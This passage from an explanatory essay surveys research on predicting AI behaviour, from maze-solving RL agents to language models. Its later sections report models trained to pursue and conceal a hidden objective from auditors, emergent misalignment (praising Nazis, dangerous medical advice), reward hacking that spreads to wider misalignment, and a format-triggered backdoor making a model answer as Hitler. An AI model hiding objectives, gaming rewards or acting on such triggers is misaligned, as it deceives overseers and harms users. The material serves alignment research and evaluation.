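Even with this restriction, the goal that best fits past behavior may be the wrong one to forecast with. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching any square in a region of a grid. The best policy was to go to the nearest one, so their behavior closely fitted the narrower goal of reaching that particular square. If someone blocked that square, an agent pursuing the wider reward would head for the next one, but a forecaster using the narrower goal would not expect this.

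MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when an agent's actions can affect a result only through some intermediate step, its behavior scores at least as high on their measure for the step as for the result. A good score in one environment therefore can't show whether the agent wants the means or the end. They acknowledge that the measure covers only the situations in which they observe the agent. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, might keep predicting behavior after the situation changes, but leave this to future work.

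Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A score measures how well an observer's model fits a system, and different observers could choose different models. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat it now or only to claim it, and whether it would settle for cream cheese. Someone can add a further condition to any description of a goal, and the mouse's past behavior may fit both versions equally well.

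### Why a held-out test answers the objection

Even if a goal is part of an observer's model, the model can still be wrong. "Turns left" and "goes to the cheese" may both fit a system's past behavior, but they predict different choices in a maze where the cheese is on the right. A held-out test in that maze can count against either description. The claim that a goal predicts behavior is empty only if the goal was inferred from that same behavior.

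The same test resolves much of the worry about how finely to describe a goal, since the choice between two descriptions matters only where they lead to different forecasts. But the forecaster has to settle the details in advance. Someone who predicted only that the mouse would go to "cheese" could claim success whether it ate the cream cheese or walked past it.

### Public forecasts about one mouse

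In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to make forecasts of this kind. Turner's theorems on power-seeking came up earlier. His team was studying one of the corner-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, this mouse started at the bottom left of mazes 3 to 25 squares wide, with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. By the end of training, it reliably reached the cheese.

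The team had finished its first round of experiments but had not yet published the results. Its members had recorded their predictions along the way, and TurnTrout promised to share the findings whether or not they matched his hunches. He asked readers what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere and which features of a maze would affect its choice. He also asked for probabilities about the network's internal workings.

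Questions in an appendix concerned *decision squares*, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Readers gave separate probabilities that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese if the cheese was closer to the decision square, if the cheese was closer to the corner, and if the decision square was closer to the corner. Each question had two versions, one for straight-line distance and one for the number of steps through the maze.

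Most forecasters expected a mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. One thought the mouse would head for the top right but turn toward the cheese when the cheese was within about five squares, and that straight-line distance would matter more than the number of steps. This forecaster had talked to the team and warned that the answers might be partly spoiled. Another expected the mouse to find the cheese in small mazes and to go to the top right first in very large ones. A third expected the mouse to be less likely to reach the cheese the farther the cheese was from the training region.

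### What the mouse did

Peli and Alex, two members of the team, ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Peli and Alex then predicted whether it would reach the cheese using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They fitted the weights on a random 80% of the mazes, checked them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with many splits.

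| Information about the maze | Accuracy on its own | Weight when the first three are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% | −1.405 |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to corner | 71.2% | not used |
| None (always forecast "cheese") | 71.4% | not used |

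Forecasts that used the first three distances together were 82.4% accurate, with over a third fewer errors than always forecasting "cheese". The negative weights mean the mouse was more likely to take the cheese when each distance was shorter. Peli and Alex warn against reading much into the exact sizes of the weights.

One forecaster had anticipated much of this pattern. They gave a 90% probability that the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner would matter and 92% that its distance in steps would. They gave about 70% for the cheese's distance from the decision square, but only about a third for the decision square's distance from the corner. The 92% forecast did poorly because, when Peli and Alex fitted the distances together, the number of steps from cheese to corner got a weight with the opposite sign, which they regard as a statistical artifact. The forecast of a sharp change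 at about five squares also did poorly, since the effect of distance seemed fairly smooth.

Readers did worse at predicting what kind of goal the mouse had. TurnTrout asked them to divide their probability among a single objective that the network plans for, several goals that become active in different contexts, and something stranger. The team's paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the network pursues several context-dependent goals. Four readers had given that answer definite probabilities of 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%. Their average surprise was 1.78 bits, compared with 1.58 for someone who considered the three answers equally likely. However, the team itself judged which answer was correct, and the boundary between several goals and something stranger is vague.

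### Why neither simple goal was enough

The forecast "the mouse seeks the cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes with a decision square, and "the mouse seeks the corner" in at most 28.6%, since the mouse sometimes reached neither. A forecaster who gave the cheese a probability of 0.99 in every maze would have averaged 1.91 bits of surprise, which is worse than the 1 bit from giving it a probability of 0.5. A forecaster who knew no goal but gave the cheese its overall frequency of 0.714 would have averaged 0.86 bits.

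Describing the mouse as having both goals, with a fixed value for each and a preference for earlier rewards, also fails to predict its choices. Such a mouse would choose based only on how many steps each goal took to reach, so it should make nearly the same choice in two mazes with the same step counts. But the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner had a clear effect of its own.

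Peli and Alex suggest that the mouse has several learned habits, each stronger in situations like those where it earned rewards. In training, the cheese, the corner and the decision square were nearly always close together when the mouse had to choose. The mouse was less drawn to the cheese in test mazes that departed further from that arrangement.

They admit that a cleverly chosen simple goal might still work. For example, the mouse might get some value each turn from being near the corner and a fixed value from being on the cheese's square, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubt that a detailed comparison would support such a goal, but they had not made one. They also call their statistics suggestive, not rigorous. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are highly correlated, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs they could drop the straight-line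 distance without losing accuracy. They chose the distances after watching videos of the same mouse, but Mini and colleagues found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions.

A commenter on the analysis objected that little could be learned about smarter agents from such a weak network, and expected "seeks the cheese" to become the better description as agents improved. Alex replied that the mouse found the cheese almost every time in training, and that a network with a quarter of the channels had learned to do the same. The commenter also predicted that a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region would find it more than 95% of the time. Alex called this a nice prediction and pointed to existing results from Langosco and colleagues. Even that mouse occasionally ignored the cheese, so a forecaster would still need to know when this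 would happen.

### Looking inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The move changed in only 11% when the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

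Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage was often enough to redirect the mouse. Four readers had given probabilities between 50% and 90% that the network would store some of its steering in such an easily interpreted form. But the mouse ignored some edited locations, just as it ignored some cheese, and moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than editing all 11 channels did.

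Rajcic and Søgaard tried to detect networks' goals from their weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Traces of a goal can still be found in a network's activity, as they were in the mouse, where some channels track the cheese. But finding those channels wasn't enough to predict when the mouse would go to the cheese, and the forecaster still needed the distances.

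### Preferences that carry over to new choices

Brown and Young tested goal descriptions on a much larger scale, with 298 agents. Each agent learned to find an object with a particular color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring) in an 8-by-8 maze. It gained a point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, while others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. In training, 108 of the agents never saw any other objects, and the rest had a wider range of training histories that included unrewarded distractors.

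Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The objects included a color and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. The 24 objects made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in the Elo system for rating chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $v_A$ and $v_B$, the probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

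$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

This formula predicts choices nobody has observed. If an agent chooses $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time, each difference in score is about 1. The difference between $A$ and $C$ must then be about 2, so the agent should choose $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time. If the agent instead preferred $C$ to $A$, no set of scores could describe its choices.

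Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of its pairs and used them to forecast the remaining quarter, repeating this until every pair had been held out. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly forecast which object the agent would reach more often. This figure excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. Brown and Young introduce it in their analysis of the 108 agents, but their appendix gives it as an average over the full set.

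This directly answers the circularity objection. The scores only summarize an agent's behavior on some pairs, yet they forecast its choices on others, where they could have been wrong. The test is limited because every object in a held-out pair had also appeared in other pairs and the mazes were of the same kind. It shows that the preferences were coherent across objects, but it doesn't show that they would carry over to a different task.

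### Forecasting from the training history

Scores like these require someone to watch the agent choose. Brown and Young also wanted to forecast an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters:

1. Describe each object by its color and shape, out of four possible colors and six possible shapes.
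2. Give each feature a value, calculated from the ten numbers, and add the values of an object's color and shape to get the value of the object.
3. Convert the values into probabilities of reaching each object or neither, where reaching neither has a value of zero.
4. Simulate each stage of training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers so that the agent becomes more likely to reach that stage's goal. Start the next stage from wherever the last one ended.

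The method also has 57 settings that are the same for every agent. They determine how quickly each feature gains value, how much training on one feature affects another, the starting values, and how effective the agents become. Brown and Young chose these settings to make the forecasts match the observed choices of many agents.

The simulated training increases

$$J = p + \tau h(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal, $h(p)$ is the entropy of that probability, which is highest at one half, and $\tau$ is one of the settings. The second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. When the goal is the only object, the slope of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1-\tau v$, where $v$ is the goal's value, so training stops at $v = 1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

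Training on a goal $g$ then changes the value of any feature or object $x$ from $v(x)$ to

$$v(x) + \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v(g)\right)\frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)},$$

where $k$ is a fitted measure of similarity. Suppose the first goal is a red cross. The fitted starting values are −1.11 for red and −0.27 for crosses, so the red cross starts at −1.38 and must rise by 2.82. The similarity is 4.52 between red and itself, 8.88 between crosses and themselves, and −0.41 between the two. This gives

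$$k(g,g) = 4.52 + 8.88 - 2 \times 0.41 = 12.57$$

after allowing for rounding. Red gets $(4.52-0.41)/12.57$, or about a third of the increase, and ends at −0.19. Crosses get the other two thirds and end at 1.63. The agent has learned to value crosses much more than red things, although every goal it saw was both.

The next table shows the results of the same update for two longer training histories. The last column gives the forecast for a choice between a blue cross and a red diamond, counting only episodes where the agent reaches one of them.

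| Training history | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond | Chooses the blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −1.05 | −0.75 | 82% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | −0.12 | 1.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | −1.07 | 0.71 | 7% |

All three agents finish with a value of 1.43 for a red cross, so the method predicts that they will do equally well on their last training task. But the agent that started with a red diamond already valued red when the red cross appeared, so it needed to learn much less about crosses. The method therefore predicts that it will make the opposite choice in the new maze.

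The percentages in the table are forecasts, but Brown and Young observed the same effects in real agents. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond before a red cross valued crosses far less than one trained only on the red cross. More generally, features from the first stage kept their value, while features shared by both goals gained more value and limited how much the new feature gained.

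### How well the history predicts

Brown and Young compared their method with a version that uses only the last training goal. In the appendix, the full method picks the object that the agent reached more often in 87.71% of pairs, and the last goal alone does so in 77.28%. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers these figures to 79.03% and 71.69%. All four figures come from the data Brown and Young used to choose the settings, so they overstate how well either version would forecast new agents.

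For held-out agents, they report a loss that is zero when the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies and grows as the two diverge.

| Test | Full history | Last goal only | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training histories held out at random | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Fitted without distractors, tested with them | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

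On histories held out at random, forecasts from the full history removed 58% of the loss that results from assigning equal probabilities, and forecasts from the last goal alone removed 44%. The second row shows the most demanding test, because the method had been given no results from a second stage. Forecasts from the full history still removed about half of the loss, compared with 30% for the last goal alone.

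Which goals were in a history mattered more than their order. A version of the method that ignored order had a loss of 0.155 on randomly held-out histories, almost as low as the full method's. Order mattered in some cases, mostly when the two goals shared a feature. The history also left some behavior unexplained. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had a loss of 0.092, compared with 0.151 for the full method on the same data, so a forecaster would have predicted more accurately by also watching the agent.

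### What a useful goal description contains

"Get the red cross" correctly describes what all three agents in the worked example learned to do by the end of training, but it doesn't predict whether they would choose a blue cross or a red diamond. A useful description of these agents' goals states how strongly each agent prefers each feature. Those preferences depend partly on earlier goals that the agent is no longer rewarded for pursuing. The cheese maze also needed a graded description, in which the pull of the cheese varied with distance.

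Graded preferences also make exclusion harder. According to the fitted values, an agent trained only on the red cross reaches a blue cross first in about 25% of episodes when a red cross is also present, and in 64% when the blue cross is the only object. An evaluator who saw the agent only in mazes with both crosses might wrongly conclude that it doesn't pursue blue ones. To exclude a preference, the evaluator has to test for it when nothing the agent prefers is present.

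Brown and Young acknowledge that their results come from one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption suits objects defined by a color and a shape, but might not work for goals whose parts matter only in combination.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, agents that differed only in their seed often made opposite choices between a green line and a yellow gem. Some of the remaining error in Brown and Young's forecasts may therefore come from chance differences that no one could predict from an agent's training history, but one seed per agent is too few to measure how much.

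The method also depends on having the right list of features and many agents to learn from. Circles were never part of a goal or a distractor in training, so the settings for circles came from how other agents responded to them in tests. A forecaster would have no settings for a new feature until someone had tested agents on it.

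## Language models with a planted or accidental objective

The maze agents could only move around and reach objects, so a forecaster had few outcomes to consider. A language model can produce almost any text, so a goal its developers didn't intend could affect a recipe, a piece of code or a reply to a bored user.

### An objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model to find its objective. Because Marks and colleagues had chosen the objective, they could also check whether knowing it let them predict the model's behavior in situations outside its training.

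The training had three stages, which Anthropic later repeated on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and finally to conceal that it did so. They left the other biases out of the second stage, so the model had encountered those only in the documents. In one held-out example from *Diff Mining* (2026), reward models supposedly give an answer in Spanish a higher score if it contains a color word.

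Suppose a user asks this model in Spanish when the next train leaves, and an ordinary model would mention a color in 10% of its replies. A forecaster who has only the list of trained biases would also predict 10%, because nothing on that list concerns Spanish. A second forecaster, who knows the objective and has read the documents, might predict 60%. If the reply mentions a red train, the surprise is 3.32 bits for the first forecaster and 0.74 bits for the second. A third, who knows the objective but hasn't read the documents, would try to work out which replies real reward models score highly, and would have no more reason to expect a color than the first.

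A forecaster can therefore predict the color word from the objective only by also knowing the model's false belief about reward models and assuming that the model acts in an ordinary conversation as though a reward model will score it. Anthropic concluded from its generalization tests that its copy of the model had internalized the objective. This suggests that the objective is a better basis for forecasting than the list of trained biases, although a forecaster would also need to know how often the model exploits a bias it has only read about.

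*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that the copy hid its objective from automated red-teaming, in which another program tries to provoke bad behavior. An evaluator who relied on those tests to exclude hazardous objectives might have ruled out the one the model actually had.

*Diff Mining* had more success by comparing the model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning. On Spanish text the comparison turned up words for colors, and on math problems it turned up a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Several of the words whose probabilities changed most were forms of "AI", a clue to what all 52 biases had in common. But someone had to think of trying Spanish text to find the Spanish bias.

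### A character in place of a goal

In other cases, nobody knew beforehand what a model would learn. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When the researchers changed the prompts to evoke coding, the rate rose to 65%. Betley, Tan and colleagues published further work on the effect in *Nature* in January 2026.

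The goal of writing insecure code fits all of the fine-tuning data but gives no reason to expect praise of Nazis. A *persona*, or character, is a better basis for forecasting. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behavior that a short description can capture. A malicious assistant, for example, might slip a security hole into someone's program and also give them bad medical advice. We can use a persona to forecast a system's behavior by considering what someone of that kind would do, but unlike a goal, a persona doesn't specify an outcome that the system is trying to bring about.

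Betley and colleagues tested this explanation with a second dataset, in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code but users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on this dataset showed no broad misalignment in the tests. The researchers suggested that the assistant had an innocent reason to write the code, so training on it didn't produce a malicious character. If the goal of writing insecure code had caused the misalignment, both datasets should have produced it.

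Few people seem to have made this forecast in advance. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalize, citing emergent misalignment as an example. Niels Warncke, who mentored their project, helped discover the effect. Their statement about the research community is weaker evidence than probabilities that people wrote down before the result.

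A hazard check could have caught this case, because eight open-ended questions were enough to reveal the problem. A check limited to the subject of the fine-tuning would have found only insecure code.

The next case is closer to ordinary training. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, studies models that learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers trained the models with the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products, and the models became misaligned in other ways too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce this outside Anthropic, notes that the conditions could easily arise by accident, because any model's training text could include documents about reward hacking.

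A forecaster who knew that these models pursued high scores could have predicted that they would cheat on new programming tasks. To predict the wider misalignment, the forecaster would also have needed the idea that cheating is a sign of bad character. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn this association from the text they are first trained on. In support, they found that telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The model could still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer implied that it was a bad assistant.

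In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it often answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained more models on the same data. In the special format, these models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the test questions.

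Here the researchers could have forecast the model's behavior very well from its self-image, which they knew in advance because they built the dataset around it. No goal appears in the data. A preference for Wagner is harmless, so a reviewer who checked the 90 answers one at a time against a list of hazards could have passed many of them. A behavioral test would also have found no problem unless it happened to use the format.

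### How well a character explains the spread

Several results from 2026 limit this explanation. *Position* (2026) argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence when it describes models in human terms. It reports experiments that fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual data. One dataset expressed aesthetic preferences and another scatological ones. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After training on the aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on the scatological ones. Another team had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code.

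A forecaster relying on the malicious character would have expected aesthetic preferences to have almost no effect. Someone could propose a different character after seeing the results, such as an assistant that enjoys provoking people, but that explanation would have the same weakness as many of the proxy goals in the game experiments. These rates are also far below GPT-4o's 20%, so a malicious character may still explain the stronger cases.

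*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a language model saved at different points in pre-training. The fine-tuning made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly from earlier to later copies. The paper conjectures that the internal representations this generalization relies on can suddenly break or recover. An evaluator who read only the fine-tuning data would have made the same forecast for every copy.

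A single word such as "malicious" can also be too coarse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured changes in eight behaviors and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed. Some models had a low overall rate despite a large shift in one behavior.

One test of the character account succeeded. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) predicted that training a model while it plays a role should have wider effects if that role is already close to the model's usual character. The researchers first trained a model to answer in its usual way even when a prefix assigned it a role such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor", then trained new behaviors under the same prefix. In all nine conditions, the new behavior spread more widely than it did without the first step. For reward hacking, a measure of how confined the behavior was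 to its training context fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor.

### Clean tests that did not carry over

Developers can try to remove emergent misalignment by mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, or adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look appropriate, called *inoculation prompting*. Dubiński and colleagues tried all three. The models then did well on the standard questions, but many still gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the training data.

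In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked the model eight standard questions 100 times each and got no misaligned answers. If the answers were independent, 800 clean results would put the rate of misaligned answers below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for questions like those in the test. One of the standard questions came from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

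The next table shows results for insecure code. In the first five rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, and in the last row it was a note that the request was for a class.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned on standard questions | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
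| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with helpful chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code mixed with helpful chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat examples | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |

The last row covers the dataset that Betley and colleagues had used as evidence for the malicious character. The innocent explanation apparently confined the misalignment to certain prompts but did not remove all of it. GPT-4o showed much less of this effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned under the same cue.

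The value of passing a test depends on how likely a bad model would be to pass it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden malicious character that appears only with code-like prompts. If such a model would pass the standard test 99% of the time, and a good model would always pass, then a pass lowers the probability only to 29.8%. If the test had used code-like prompts, a pass would have lowered it almost to zero.

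An evaluator who knows about the insecure code in the training data would think of trying code-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone without this knowledge would guess the right cue, and some cues are hard to guess even with it. They repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added during training. Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler almost every time a prompt included both the special format and the instruction, but rarely or never when it included only the format. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did in 90% of replies, although they differed only in their random seed.

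Anthropic's reward-hacking study had a similar result with more realistic tests. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

So a correct description of the character isn't enough for a forecast. The forecaster also needs to know which situations bring it out.

### Errors that serve no goal

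A goal or a character can forecast a failure only if the system fails in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is consistent. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and *variance* is how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error due to variance. It is 0 if every error is the same and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

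The table compares three models on a question with four options, of which A is correct. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and its error is the squared distance from $(1,0,0,0)$. The last column gives the average surprise of a forecaster who knows exactly how often the model chooses each option.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Remaining surprise |
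|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.79 bits |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but the third is harder to forecast. Knowing more about its goal would not reduce the 1.79 bits, because its choice varies while the goal stays the same. The study's main results use a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities, and a version based on squared distances shows the same pattern.

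Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took, partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But even among attempts at the same science question, the half with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence than the other half, although accuracy was similar.

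In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the right point on average, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up more of the remaining error.

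Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the training objectives were close to the intended ones. Where developers reward the wrong thing, as in reward hacking, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable. They also found that combining several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, which helps when a system can try again but not when its first action is irreversible.

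The two parts of the error don't correspond exactly to having a goal and lacking one. A model that always picks B may just believe that B is correct. On programming tasks, the study records which tests the model's code passes. A model that always cheated but used a different trick each time would show high variance even though its aim was constant. Someone who knew that aim could predict that the model would cheat, but not which trick it would use.

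### A language model looking for a square

The language-model agent that was drawn to a useless key is a simpler case, because it was told its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, on text versions of grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The agent could see the whole grid and was instructed to reach a goal square. Its moves were less accurate and less predictable in larger grids and those with more walls, and it generally did worse farther from the goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

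This is good evidence that the stated goal guided the agent, since an agent that only favored one side of the grid would have done worse after a reflection. The goal also predicted the agent's behavior very accurately in small tasks. In the grids with a locked door, 98.7% of the agent's moves were optimal.

Without the door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. A forecaster who reasoned that the goal didn't require a key, and gave a pickup a probability of 0.01, would have averaged 1.14 bits of surprise, slightly worse than the 1 bit from a forecast of 0.5. A forecaster who knew the 17% rate would have averaged 0.66 bits. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, although neither route served its goal better.

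### Forecasts before training

Since the discovery of emergent misalignment, several groups have tried to forecast how a model will generalize before they train it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of over 5,000 questions, each about whether training on a particular dataset would make a particular model significantly worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or sycophancy. They tested forecasters on new datasets and on five models stronger than any used to develop the method. The failure in question appeared in about 22% of the test cases.

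Chen and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a random case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that were just asked for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448. Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.801. On a balanced set, where half the cases were failures, it was right 69.7% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always forecasting a 22% chance of failure.

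Chen and colleagues have an AI system read the dataset and rate how coherently it pushes toward each kind of misbehavior. A simple statistical model then combines that rating with three other numbers: the highest rating for any kind of misbehavior, how often the failure in question usually appears, and how often the untrained model already shows it. The forecast relied almost entirely on the highest rating, which they chose to capture a broadly misaligned persona. They therefore used a character to forecast behavior in advance, and this worked better than looking for each hazard separately.

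However, they measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. When they used their ratings to remove suspicious training examples, the models usually did better on those questions but did not clearly improve in open-ended conversations.

Reading the data can't help if nothing in it looks suspicious. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that appear unrelated to a topic but still change a model's preferences about it. They averaged the model's internal activity over a dataset and added that average to its activity while it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" This imitates some effects of training without changing the model. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the target.

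| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, one was in the right direction but far too low, and one was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and kept the one that gave the best result, so even the close forecasts look better than they would have in a real test.

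Hunter and colleagues studied how strengthening one trait changes others. They covered 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, in three models. The next table shows how well various forecasts matched the effects of training on examples. A correlation of 1 means a forecast ranked every effect correctly.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
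| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without access to the results | About 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

The last row covers a test of whether ordinary ideas of character apply to these models. Those ideas help a little in predicting behavior, but some of the errors were serious. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring toward users, the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Someone writing a hazard list would be unlikely to include cooperation as something to check before training.

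The effects also depended on how the researchers produced the trait. The effects of training on examples and training by reward correlated at only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues consider this a problem for the strong form of the *persona selection model*, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned from text. If the trait determined which character training selected, the training method should matter less.

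### Forecasts between training and release

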